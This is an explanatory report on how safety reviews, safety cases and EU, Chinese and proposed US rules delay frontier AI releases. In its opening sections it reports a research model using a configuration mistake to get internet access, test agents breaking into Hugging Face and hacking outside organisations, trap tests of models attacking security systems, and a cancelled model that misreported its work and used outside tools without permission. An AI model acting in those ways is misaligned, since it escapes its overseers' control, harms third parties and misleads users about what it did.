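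OpenAI paused training again in September after an internal research model used a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access, according to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after cutting off internet access for frontier training. CNA dates the incident to 2 September, and the Press Trust of India dates it to 20 September. The later date fits better because OpenAI announced the pause in the last third of the month. In that case the pause lasted at most 11 days.

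### The cancelled model

At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had just paused.

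These faults matter more in a model that is good at hacking. In its September announcement, OpenAI had named two ways a model like Astra could cause serious harm: criminals could misuse it, or it could take unauthorised actions by itself. Safeguards against criminals do little about the second danger, so a model's tendency to ignore the limits of its task weakens one of the main reasons for thinking Astra was safe to release.

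OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the cancellation was part of the normal course of business because users would not have liked the model. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model its customers wanted. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later presented the decision as a safety measure, giving GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

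OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. It released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If GPT-6.2 Astra counts as its replacement, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better Astra, depending on the planned date in October.

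The gap between the two Astra releases was 75 days, the third longest between OpenAI's main releases since GPT-5. In October, between the two, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it also rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI claimed that Terra performed as well as GPT-6 Astra on a set of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token (a token is a small piece of text). It also reported that Terra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within the limits of its task and to be honest about problems, the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra got worse.

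OpenAI hoped to put GPT-6.1 Astra's base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it, so it lost a round of post-training but kept the much more expensive pre-training. Days after GPT-6 Astra's release, a LessWrong commentary on its system card claimed that GPT-6.1 already existed and that OpenAI could train such a model largely within a week. If that is right, training took up only a small part of the seven weeks between the cancellation and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the rest went on other things, perhaps better alignment training, testing and waiting for OpenAI's systems to come back into use on 1 October.

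### What a safety case contains

In both decisions OpenAI had to judge whether it had enough evidence that a model was safe. A safety case sets out that judgement so that others can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They come from industries where failures can kill people, such as aviation and nuclear power. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers can use them for decisions about internal deployment as well as release.

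A safety case starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model to paying customers does not create an unacceptable risk of a serious cyberattack". An argument breaks the claim into smaller claims and explains why the main claim is true if the smaller ones are. Evidence supports each smaller claim. A reviewer who did not write the case then looks for gaps in it and decides whether the case is good enough.

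OpenAI's September announcement about Astra contains most of the material for a safety case, though OpenAI did not present it as one. The claim is that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. The argument is that serious harm would have to come either from criminals or from the model's own unauthorised actions, and that several layers of protection guard against each. On misuse by criminals, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised actions, it set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

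Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so a safety case would depend on the classifiers and monitors to stop those requests. If they stopped nine out of ten, fewer than 1% of all the requests would get through. That estimate assumes the layers fail independently, but an attacker will look for requests that get past all of them at once. A reviewer would therefore want evidence of how the layers perform together against a determined attacker. OpenAI was still running a new round of red-teaming on 1 September, when it announced that the safeguards were good enough for release.

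At OpenAI the reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can approve a release or ask for more tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Company leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them. Anthropic has committed to writing an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Google DeepMind uses internal safety councils. Internal reviewers know the systems well and can start early, which saves time, but they work for a company that wants to launch.

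### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

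Several senior managers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded in time to a high-priority alert, the run would pause automatically.

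The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures in the guidelines. Developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating and attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models train) to find weak points. They would also track how often a model recognises a test, and set limits beyond which training could not continue. Records of agents' actions would go into storage that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

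OpenAI widened the approach within two months. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. The company acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

A review before training continues could cause a longer delay than one before release. During a release review, staff may be able to use the finished model, whereas a paused run produces nothing. Overlapping the review with training is also harder, because some of the evidence about a run must come from its starting checkpoint, which does not exist until the previous run ends. If the LessWrong estimate is right and a round of training takes about a week, a two-week review with no overlap would triple the length of each round, while a two-day review would add less than a third. Developers run many such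 rounds, so the length of the review would largely determine the pace of progress.

Competition gives a developer a reason to keep reviews short. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI proposed that all developers show that their safeguards work before passing agreed capability thresholds, but left open where the thresholds would be and how a developer would pass. The British government's institute, UK AISI, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now appear earlier, during development itself. The institute wants to help write technical standards but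 is not seeking to make them compulsory.

### How long a safety case takes

There is little hard evidence on how long this takes. One example is Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its work, which came out about five months after the model, with an outside review by METR. Those five months include the writing, Anthropic's internal review, METR's review and any time the draft spent waiting, and the dates don't show how long each took. Opus 4 was already on the market, so no launch depended on the report. A team under pressure to launch, with earlier reports to build on, should need less time.

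Astra's timetable was much shorter. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm how dangerous the model was, strengthen the safeguards and decide that they were sufficient. It used internal reviewers and treated the work as one of its most urgent projects. The two examples are not directly comparable, but they suggest a serious review can take anything from a few weeks to several months.

The formula for release delay also applies to safety cases. Writing and review replace the queue and the test, the writers' head start before the model is ready to launch replaces the overlap, and rework (new experiments and a second review) replaces remediation. Durations in the table are in days and are illustrative, except the five months Anthropic's report took.

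| Situation | Writing | Review | Head start | Rework | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small update to an existing case | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| New case | 42 | 21 | 35 | 0 | 28 |
| New case in which the reviewers find a gap | 42 | 21 | 35 | 35 | 63 |
| Anthropic's five months as a condition of release | 150 in total | included | 0 | 0 | 150 |

A 63-day delay is longer than the average gap between OpenAI's main releases, so a single team that spent that long on each model would build up a backlog.

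Safety cases are most likely to add months when a model reaches a new level of danger, because the developer has to build and test new safeguards. They can also take months when reviewers ask for evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce, a problem Apollo Research had with Claude Opus 4.6. Outside reviewers can add time too if they first have to negotiate access and learn how the developer's systems work.

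Later models at the same level should be quicker to review. GPT-6.1 Terra kept the protections that OpenAI had built for Astra, so the company could presumably reuse much of the argument for them and focus on what had changed. OpenAI has also built automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases. But a developer cannot reuse evidence about a model's behaviour without checking it again. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra, despite the small change in version number.

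### Review before release and after it

A pre-release review can stop a launch quickly. Less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI had enough test results to rule out releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Finding a serious fault is usually quicker than showing that a model has none. Good reviews may therefore take longer to clear safe models than to reject unsafe ones, which is frustrating for developers but hard to avoid.

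A review after release doesn't delay the model, and the reviewers can study the final version and how people use it. METR reviewed the Opus 4 report this way, but by then customers had been using Opus 4 for about five months and Anthropic had already released Sonnet 4.5. If METR had found a dangerous flaw, Anthropic would have had to fix or withdraw a model that people relied on. The Fable 5 shutdown was so disruptive for the same reason.

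Astra's documents show how a little more time before launch might have helped. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day, 3 September, and revised its alignment section on 9 September. The revision clarified how the trap tests related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face break-in, and added that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. Readers needed to know this to judge one of the main results that OpenAI had announced before the launch. Publishing the card a week before launch would have given outsiders time to ask about it, and would have delayed the release by at most a week, or possibly not at all if OpenAI had the results ready in time.

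The same choice arises with training. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had already restarted training, and waiting for the report would have extended the September pause by three weeks.

A developer could combine the two by doing a short review before each launch and a more thorough one afterwards, which would serve as a first draft of the next model's safety case. This works only if the thorough review ends before the next model is ready. At OpenAI's average pace, two more models would come out during a five-month review. This approach also wouldn't prevent harm that happens before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, so a review at or after launch would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

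## Rules already in force in the European Union and China

OpenAI wrote the rules that delayed Astra and can change them, but developers must follow government rules to offer a frontier model in the European Union or run a public chatbot in China. The EU requires developers to assess a model's risks and report to a regulator, but lets them choose the launch date. In China, developers can't launch until the regulator accepts their filing.

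### Duties for the most capable models in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Under Article 55, the provider of such a model has to evaluate it, including by attacking it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

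These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cutoff, so it does not qualify for this grace period.

The Act does not set a length for the evaluations. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act but must show compliance another way.

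### Whose time the 20 business days measure

An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

The 20 days are therefore working time for the evaluators, not a period for a regulator to review the model, and no waiting period follows them. They apply first to the developer's own teams, and the next part of the appendix extends the same standard of adequate time to independent outside evaluators.

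Because the figure is an example, signatories have more flexibility than they would under a fixed minimum. A developer could probably justify allowing a few days for a familiar automated test, but would find it much harder to justify allowing one week for an outside team that had to build a new test for a new danger. Chen also quotes AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, under which at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. The two documents give the same number, but neither passage includes evidence that 20 days of testing catch more problems than 15.

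Evaluators need access to the model as well as time. The Code requires "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels, from querying the model with minimal information about it to full access to its internal workings. A twenty-day evaluation at the first level would be very different from one at the third.

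A developer can skip outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through the full process. The new model must create no materially different risk scenario, and its scores on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra might have qualified if its hacking scores were no higher than GPT-5.5's, but a flagship that is clearly better than its predecessor could not qualify. This exemption addresses much of the worry that a uniform testing window would burden small updates the most.

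A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. If it waited until the model was ready to start searching, the search and the test together would take 40 business days, or eight weeks.

### Four weeks beside current practice

Twenty business days (28 calendar days) is longer than most outside tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which usually took one to three weeks. The next table shows how much later a launch could be if a developer extended such a test to 20 business days and added all the extra time at the end.

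| Outside test now | Extra time needed | Largest added delay | Share of a 56-day release interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 15 business days | 21 days | 38% |
| 2 weeks | 10 business days | 14 days | 25% |
| 3 weeks | 5 business days | 7 days | 13% |

A developer that gave testers a version of the model one to three weeks earlier than it does now could avoid the added delay entirely. The Code allows for this, since it does not require evaluators to spend the 20 days on the final version, and it calls for signatories to include a safety margin for improvements in capability after the assessment. However, a developer must revise its assessment if later training materially changes what the model can do.

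A 28-day test would take up half of OpenAI's average release interval, so one team could keep up. The team would have no time to spare at the shortest intervals, since two of OpenAI's were exactly 28 days and Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are dated 24 days apart.

These figures assume that testers study different risks at the same time. The Code requires every signatory to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A single team that spent 20 business days on each in turn would need 16 weeks, twice the average interval. Developers therefore need several specialist teams, which is easier for OpenAI or Google than for a small company.

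OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code before UK AISI spent three working days testing Claude Opus 4.6 and SecureBio spent eight days testing GPT-5.5. These short tests do not necessarily mean that either company broke the Code. The companies' own teams may have worked on the same risks for much longer, and a government institute that tests a model by voluntary agreement may not be the evaluator a developer relies on for the Code. The short tests do suggest that signing the Code did not make four weeks the normal length of outside testing.

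### The model report

A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places a model on the EU market. The report must include the signatory's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and an account of how it decided to proceed. It must also include the relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and a description of how the signatory intends to develop the model over the following six months.

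A signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the signatory's reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the overall risks. If a model came out 28 days before its successor, the AI Office could receive the full report only a week before the next launch.

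The Code requires the developer to submit the report to the AI Office, but the Office does not have to approve it. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself, and can launch on the day it submits the report.

If the developer concludes that the risks are unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. If the first assessment took four weeks, the fixes one week and the second assessment another four, the process would last 63 days, longer than the average gap between OpenAI's releases. The second assessment should usually be shorter, because developers need not repeat the parts of the first that are still appropriate.

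Two other deadlines could affect a launch. A signatory must confirm its safety framework, the document that sets out its general procedures, at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. This mainly affects a company's first model under the Code, since later models can use the same framework. The second deadline, which matters more often, applies when a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its case for accepting the risks. The developer must then finish a new assessment and update its report before it offers the changed version. A developer that improves its models continuously could therefore need several assessments between two numbered releases.

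If the AI Office had to approve each report, a shortage of staff would delay model releases, whereas under a notice system it leaves reports unread for longer. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

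### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the office could engage with developers only informally until 2 August 2026. It can now enforce the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

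The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office normally begins with a request for information and can run its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient. Such an evaluation is part of an investigation, so not every model goes through a government test, and a developer that hears nothing from the AI Office can go ahead with its launch.

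The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers were left out of the first requests because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

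The questions about outside evaluations could eventually lengthen testing, since a company that gave its evaluators three days would have to defend that choice to a regulator that can fine it. No published testing times show this effect yet. Chen's list ends with a model released in April 2026, more than three months before enforcement began.

The Commission has paid more attention to what happened during tests than to their length. On 31 July it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models hacked outside organisations, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By mid-October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If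 it does, the Commission could intervene while a model is still in development; otherwise, the Commission's influence will mostly begin at release.

### Late launches in Europe

No developer is publicly known to have delayed or withheld a frontier model in Europe because of the testing time or model report the Code requires. Some AI products do reach Europe late, but mostly for other or mixed reasons.

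Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) gives three examples of products that had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU by October 2026: Apple's revamped Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, dots. It links the gap to a combination of EU rules on data protection, interoperability and AI. Interoperability rules are part of competition policy and require large technology companies to let rivals' products work with their own. Data protection rules can also slow a launch, according to a study reported in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). An assistant that reads a user's messages and controls other apps raises both issues, even if its underlying model has passed every safety test.

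The length of a European delay is some evidence of its cause. If a developer started a 20-business-day test on the day of its American launch and found nothing to fix, Europeans would get the model four weeks later. A delay of several months would need another explanation, such as a serious safety problem, a dispute over data or a business decision. A developer that ran the test before its American launch would have no reason to delay the European release for it.

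The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, faced a different kind of delay when it had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May 2026, and the agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The two sides had spent months negotiating the kind of access, and American restrictions on foreign users complicated the talks. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The AI Office had its enforcement powers by then, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for the agreement.

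### China's security assessment and filing

China's rules apply to services that companies offer to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers general-purpose chatbots. The provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, examines the application first, and the national office then decides.

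The assessment is mainly about content. Technical requirements from 2024, which China later developed into a national standard, list 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of other people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must put at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permissible ones. Staff also check samples of the training data. A company can run such a test in days, but it provides little information about the hacking or biological skills that UK AISI and CAISI test for.

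The filing takes much longer than the test. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the regulator. The CAC publishes the date it accepted each service but not the date of the application, so outsiders cannot calculate a typical wait. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said the company had failed the first time without a clear explanation and the whole process had taken months.

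In an early example, Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023 and to the general public on 31 August, 168 days later. Much of that wait was for the rules themselves, which took effect only 16 days before the public launch. Later applicants had settled rules to work with, and the CAC accepted 238 services in 2024. A developer that builds an app on an already accepted model usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office.

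The Interim Measures do not mention the release of model weights, the parameters that let others run a model on their own computers. They also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore apparently publish its weights or offer the model abroad before regulators accept the filing for its domestic chatbot. Its staff can also use the model during that time. The filing can delay the Chinese public's access by months while hardly delaying the development of AI capabilities.

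### Notice, approval and time limits

In the voluntary American review under Executive Order 14409, government agencies do the testing themselves, whereas in Europe and China the developer arranges the tests.

| | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding duties, with a voluntary code for meeting them | Binding for public services | Voluntary |
| Main subject of the tests | Severe risks from the model | Content of the answers | Hacking ability |
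| Approval or notice | Notice | Approval in practice | Neither in law, though OpenAI sought agreement for GPT-5.6 |
| Time | At least 20 business days as an example of adequate testing time | No fixed limit, and reports of months | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Weights anyone can download | Covered | Not mentioned | Reportedly excluded |

A developer can plan a launch around the European figure by starting its tests early, and around the American limit because 30 days is the maximum. The Chinese process is too unpredictable for reliable planning, since the regulator can reject an application and has no published deadline for answering the next one. The American process became similarly unpredictable for OpenAI with GPT-5.6, because the visible wait came after the 30-day window, in a stage with no time limit.

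## Bills in Congress that would set a legal time limit for review

Under the voluntary US review, OpenAI had no firm date for the public launch of GPT-5.6. In November 2026, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would make the review mandatory and set a deadline for the government to finish it. By early December, members of Congress had also put forward three broader proposals for regulating frontier models, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft.

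### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, it would direct the Commerce Department to work with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials to write regulations for "covered foundation models". Those regulations would probably determine how many releases need a review.

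Before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This review would be broader than the one under Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking.

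The NSA would have 30 days to review a model. It could extend the review once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, which described the bill when Gottheimer announced it in September. If the NSA made recommendations, the developer would generally have to carry them out before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

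The deadline therefore limits the time for testing but not for repairs. If the NSA reports on day 30 and the developer needs 14 days to fix the problems it found, the model comes out on day 44. If the fix counts as a substantial modification, a second 30-day review would push the release to day 74. Retraining the model might count, but a repair like the new classifier for Claude Fable 5, which left the underlying model unchanged, probably would not.

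If the 30 days start when the NSA receives the model, a developer can work out its latest possible release date. If they start only when officials accept the paperwork as complete, the NSA could gain time by asking for more information, and a developer that submitted too little could lose weeks.

If the bill's 30-day review had begun when OpenAI first showed GPT-5.6 to officials, about a month before the limited preview of 26 June, it would have ended at about the time of the preview. With the extension, it could have lasted until late July, more than two weeks after the public release. The bill could thus have given the government more time than it took, but only if officials had used the extension. The commerce secretary also could not have asked for more agencies to test the model without a deadline.

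Gottheimer wants the government to examine models before they reach users, so the bill apparently doesn't restrict internal deployment. A developer's staff could keep using a model during the review, including to build the next one. In that case the bill would delay releases but have almost no effect on how quickly capabilities advance.

### Thirty and sixty days in an eight-week cycle

OpenAI's main releases since GPT-5 have come 56 days apart on average. The table shows how much a review would delay a model's launch if the developer submitted a nearly finished version some days before the model was ready. It assumes that the NSA uses all the time it is allowed and finds nothing to fix.

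| Submitted before the model is ready | Delay with a 30-day review | Share of 56 days | Delay with a 60-day review | Share of 56 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 30 days | 54% | 60 days | 107% |
| 14 days | 16 days | 29% | 46 days | 82% |
| 28 days | 2 days | 4% | 32 days | 57% |

Four weeks of overlap would cover nearly all of a 30-day review. To cover a 60-day review, a developer that releases a new model every 56 days would have to submit each one before it had finished the previous one, and the submitted version would probably differ a lot from the released one. Overlap is also risky under this bill because the NSA might have to start again if the developer substantially changed the model after submitting it.

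Neither review would make releases less frequent for long, because each model's review would have its own deadline. If each 60-day review began only after the model was finished, the first model under the law would come out 116 days after its predecessor. After that, the public would again get a new model every 56 days, but each would be 60 days old. The developer would finish the next model four days before releasing the current one, so the public would always be at least one version behind.

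A long review might lead developers to skip some releases. A 60-day review starting on GPT-5.4's actual release date, 5 March 2026, would have held it until 4 May. GPT-5.5 was out by 23 April, so it would have been ready 11 days before the public could use GPT-5.4, and OpenAI might have decided that GPT-5.4 was not worth releasing. Developers could instead bundle small improvements into fewer, larger releases, which would leave the public with older models but give the NSA fewer to test.

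### What default release does to a review

Default release, which lets a developer deploy a model if the agency misses its deadline, caps the delay that a slow or overworked agency can cause. In the earlier example, a single team needed 60 days for each model, and the wait grew by four days with every release. That backlog cannot form under a legal deadline with default release, because each model can come out whether or not the team has finished.

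A time limit also makes the review only as strong as the reviewer's capacity, as the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argued in June 2026 about a similar design. When an agency has too few testers, default release lets models out with less testing, while an approval requirement makes developers wait.

Three releases from the summer of 2026 show how this could happen. Suppose one team needs 30 days to test each model, tests one model at a time, and stops testing a model when its deadline passes. The team receives Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on the dates below.

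| Model | Ready for review | 30-day deadline | Days of testing | 60-day deadline | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 30 July | 30 | 29 August | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 8 August | 9 | 7 September | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 23 August | 15 | 22 September | 24 |

With 30-day deadlines, the team would have only nine days for GPT-5.6, a model that worried officials enough to ask for a limited launch. Extensions would fix most of the problem but would delay every model's public release by a month. An understaffed agency would have good reason to extend reviews routinely, so developers might have to plan for 60 days rather than 30.

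The number of teams needed to keep up is easy to estimate:

teams = developers × days of work per model ÷ release interval

Five companies have agreements to give CAISI early access. If each released a covered model every 56 days, the reviewer would need about 2.7 teams for 30-day reviews and 5.4 for 60-day reviews. In practice it would need more, because releases come in clusters and substantial modifications also need review.

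The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and is much larger than CAISI, which gets about $10 million a year. Biological weapons are further from its usual work, so it would probably have to borrow experts from other agencies. A team still missing the right biologist on day 30 would be unable to finish its review.

Default release also changes each side's incentives. A developer benefits if its model arrives when reviewers are busy. The NSA might send a broad list of recommendations on the last day to avoid losing its say, because recommendations can delay deployment but a missed deadline cannot. Congress could discourage both tactics by requiring the NSA to publish which reviews it completed and to give reasons for each recommendation. Without such a record, customers might assume that a model had passed a review when the time had run out.

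### Proposals without a fixed deadline

The other proposals also give the government ways to stop a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by Hashim, Irwin and Ford in the newsletter Transformer, compares three of them and describes no fixed review period in any. The proposals differ most in what happens to a model if the government does nothing.

| Proposal | Who tests | Time limit | If the government makes no decision | Internal use |
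|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer can deploy after the deadline | Apparently not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organisations | None described | The release goes ahead | An emergency order can stop it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | None described | No release without approval | Not described |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | None described | Release depends on meeting federal standards | Tests come before it |
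| Anthropic's October draft | Outside evaluators, who certify themselves | None described | The release goes ahead | A court can stop it |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The text from Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, defines an assessment as a review of whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and repairs are adequate. Because assessors would review the company as a whole, assessments should delay individual launches less than testing every model would. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order could cause both a release delay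 and a capability delay, but only in rare cases.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version, as described in her 19 November summary, would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the July version would have overridden many of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

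Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, although the White House denies that companies need its permission. If the bill sets no deadline, there would be no limit on how long a shortage of testers could delay a release, as with China's filing process. Without a deadline, approval would also mean more than in a system where models can be released once time runs out, since a model could not come out just because the regulator was slow.

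The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They released an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

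The draft could slow development. Tests before internal deployment would keep a developer's staff from using a finished model, so even a short wait could delay capability gains. CAISI could also require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which could delay the next model much more than any test.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would start only 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. A developer that released a model every 56 days would release nine or ten more in that time. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, so the law would work mainly through those orders for the first 18 months. But CAISI would need time to hire evaluators and write standards. If the duties began before it had enough staff, developers could face the backlog that default release is meant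 to prevent.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill, a leaked copy of which Politico published on 16 October, puts the burden on the government. Outside evaluators would have to review each developer and its models regularly and report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence.

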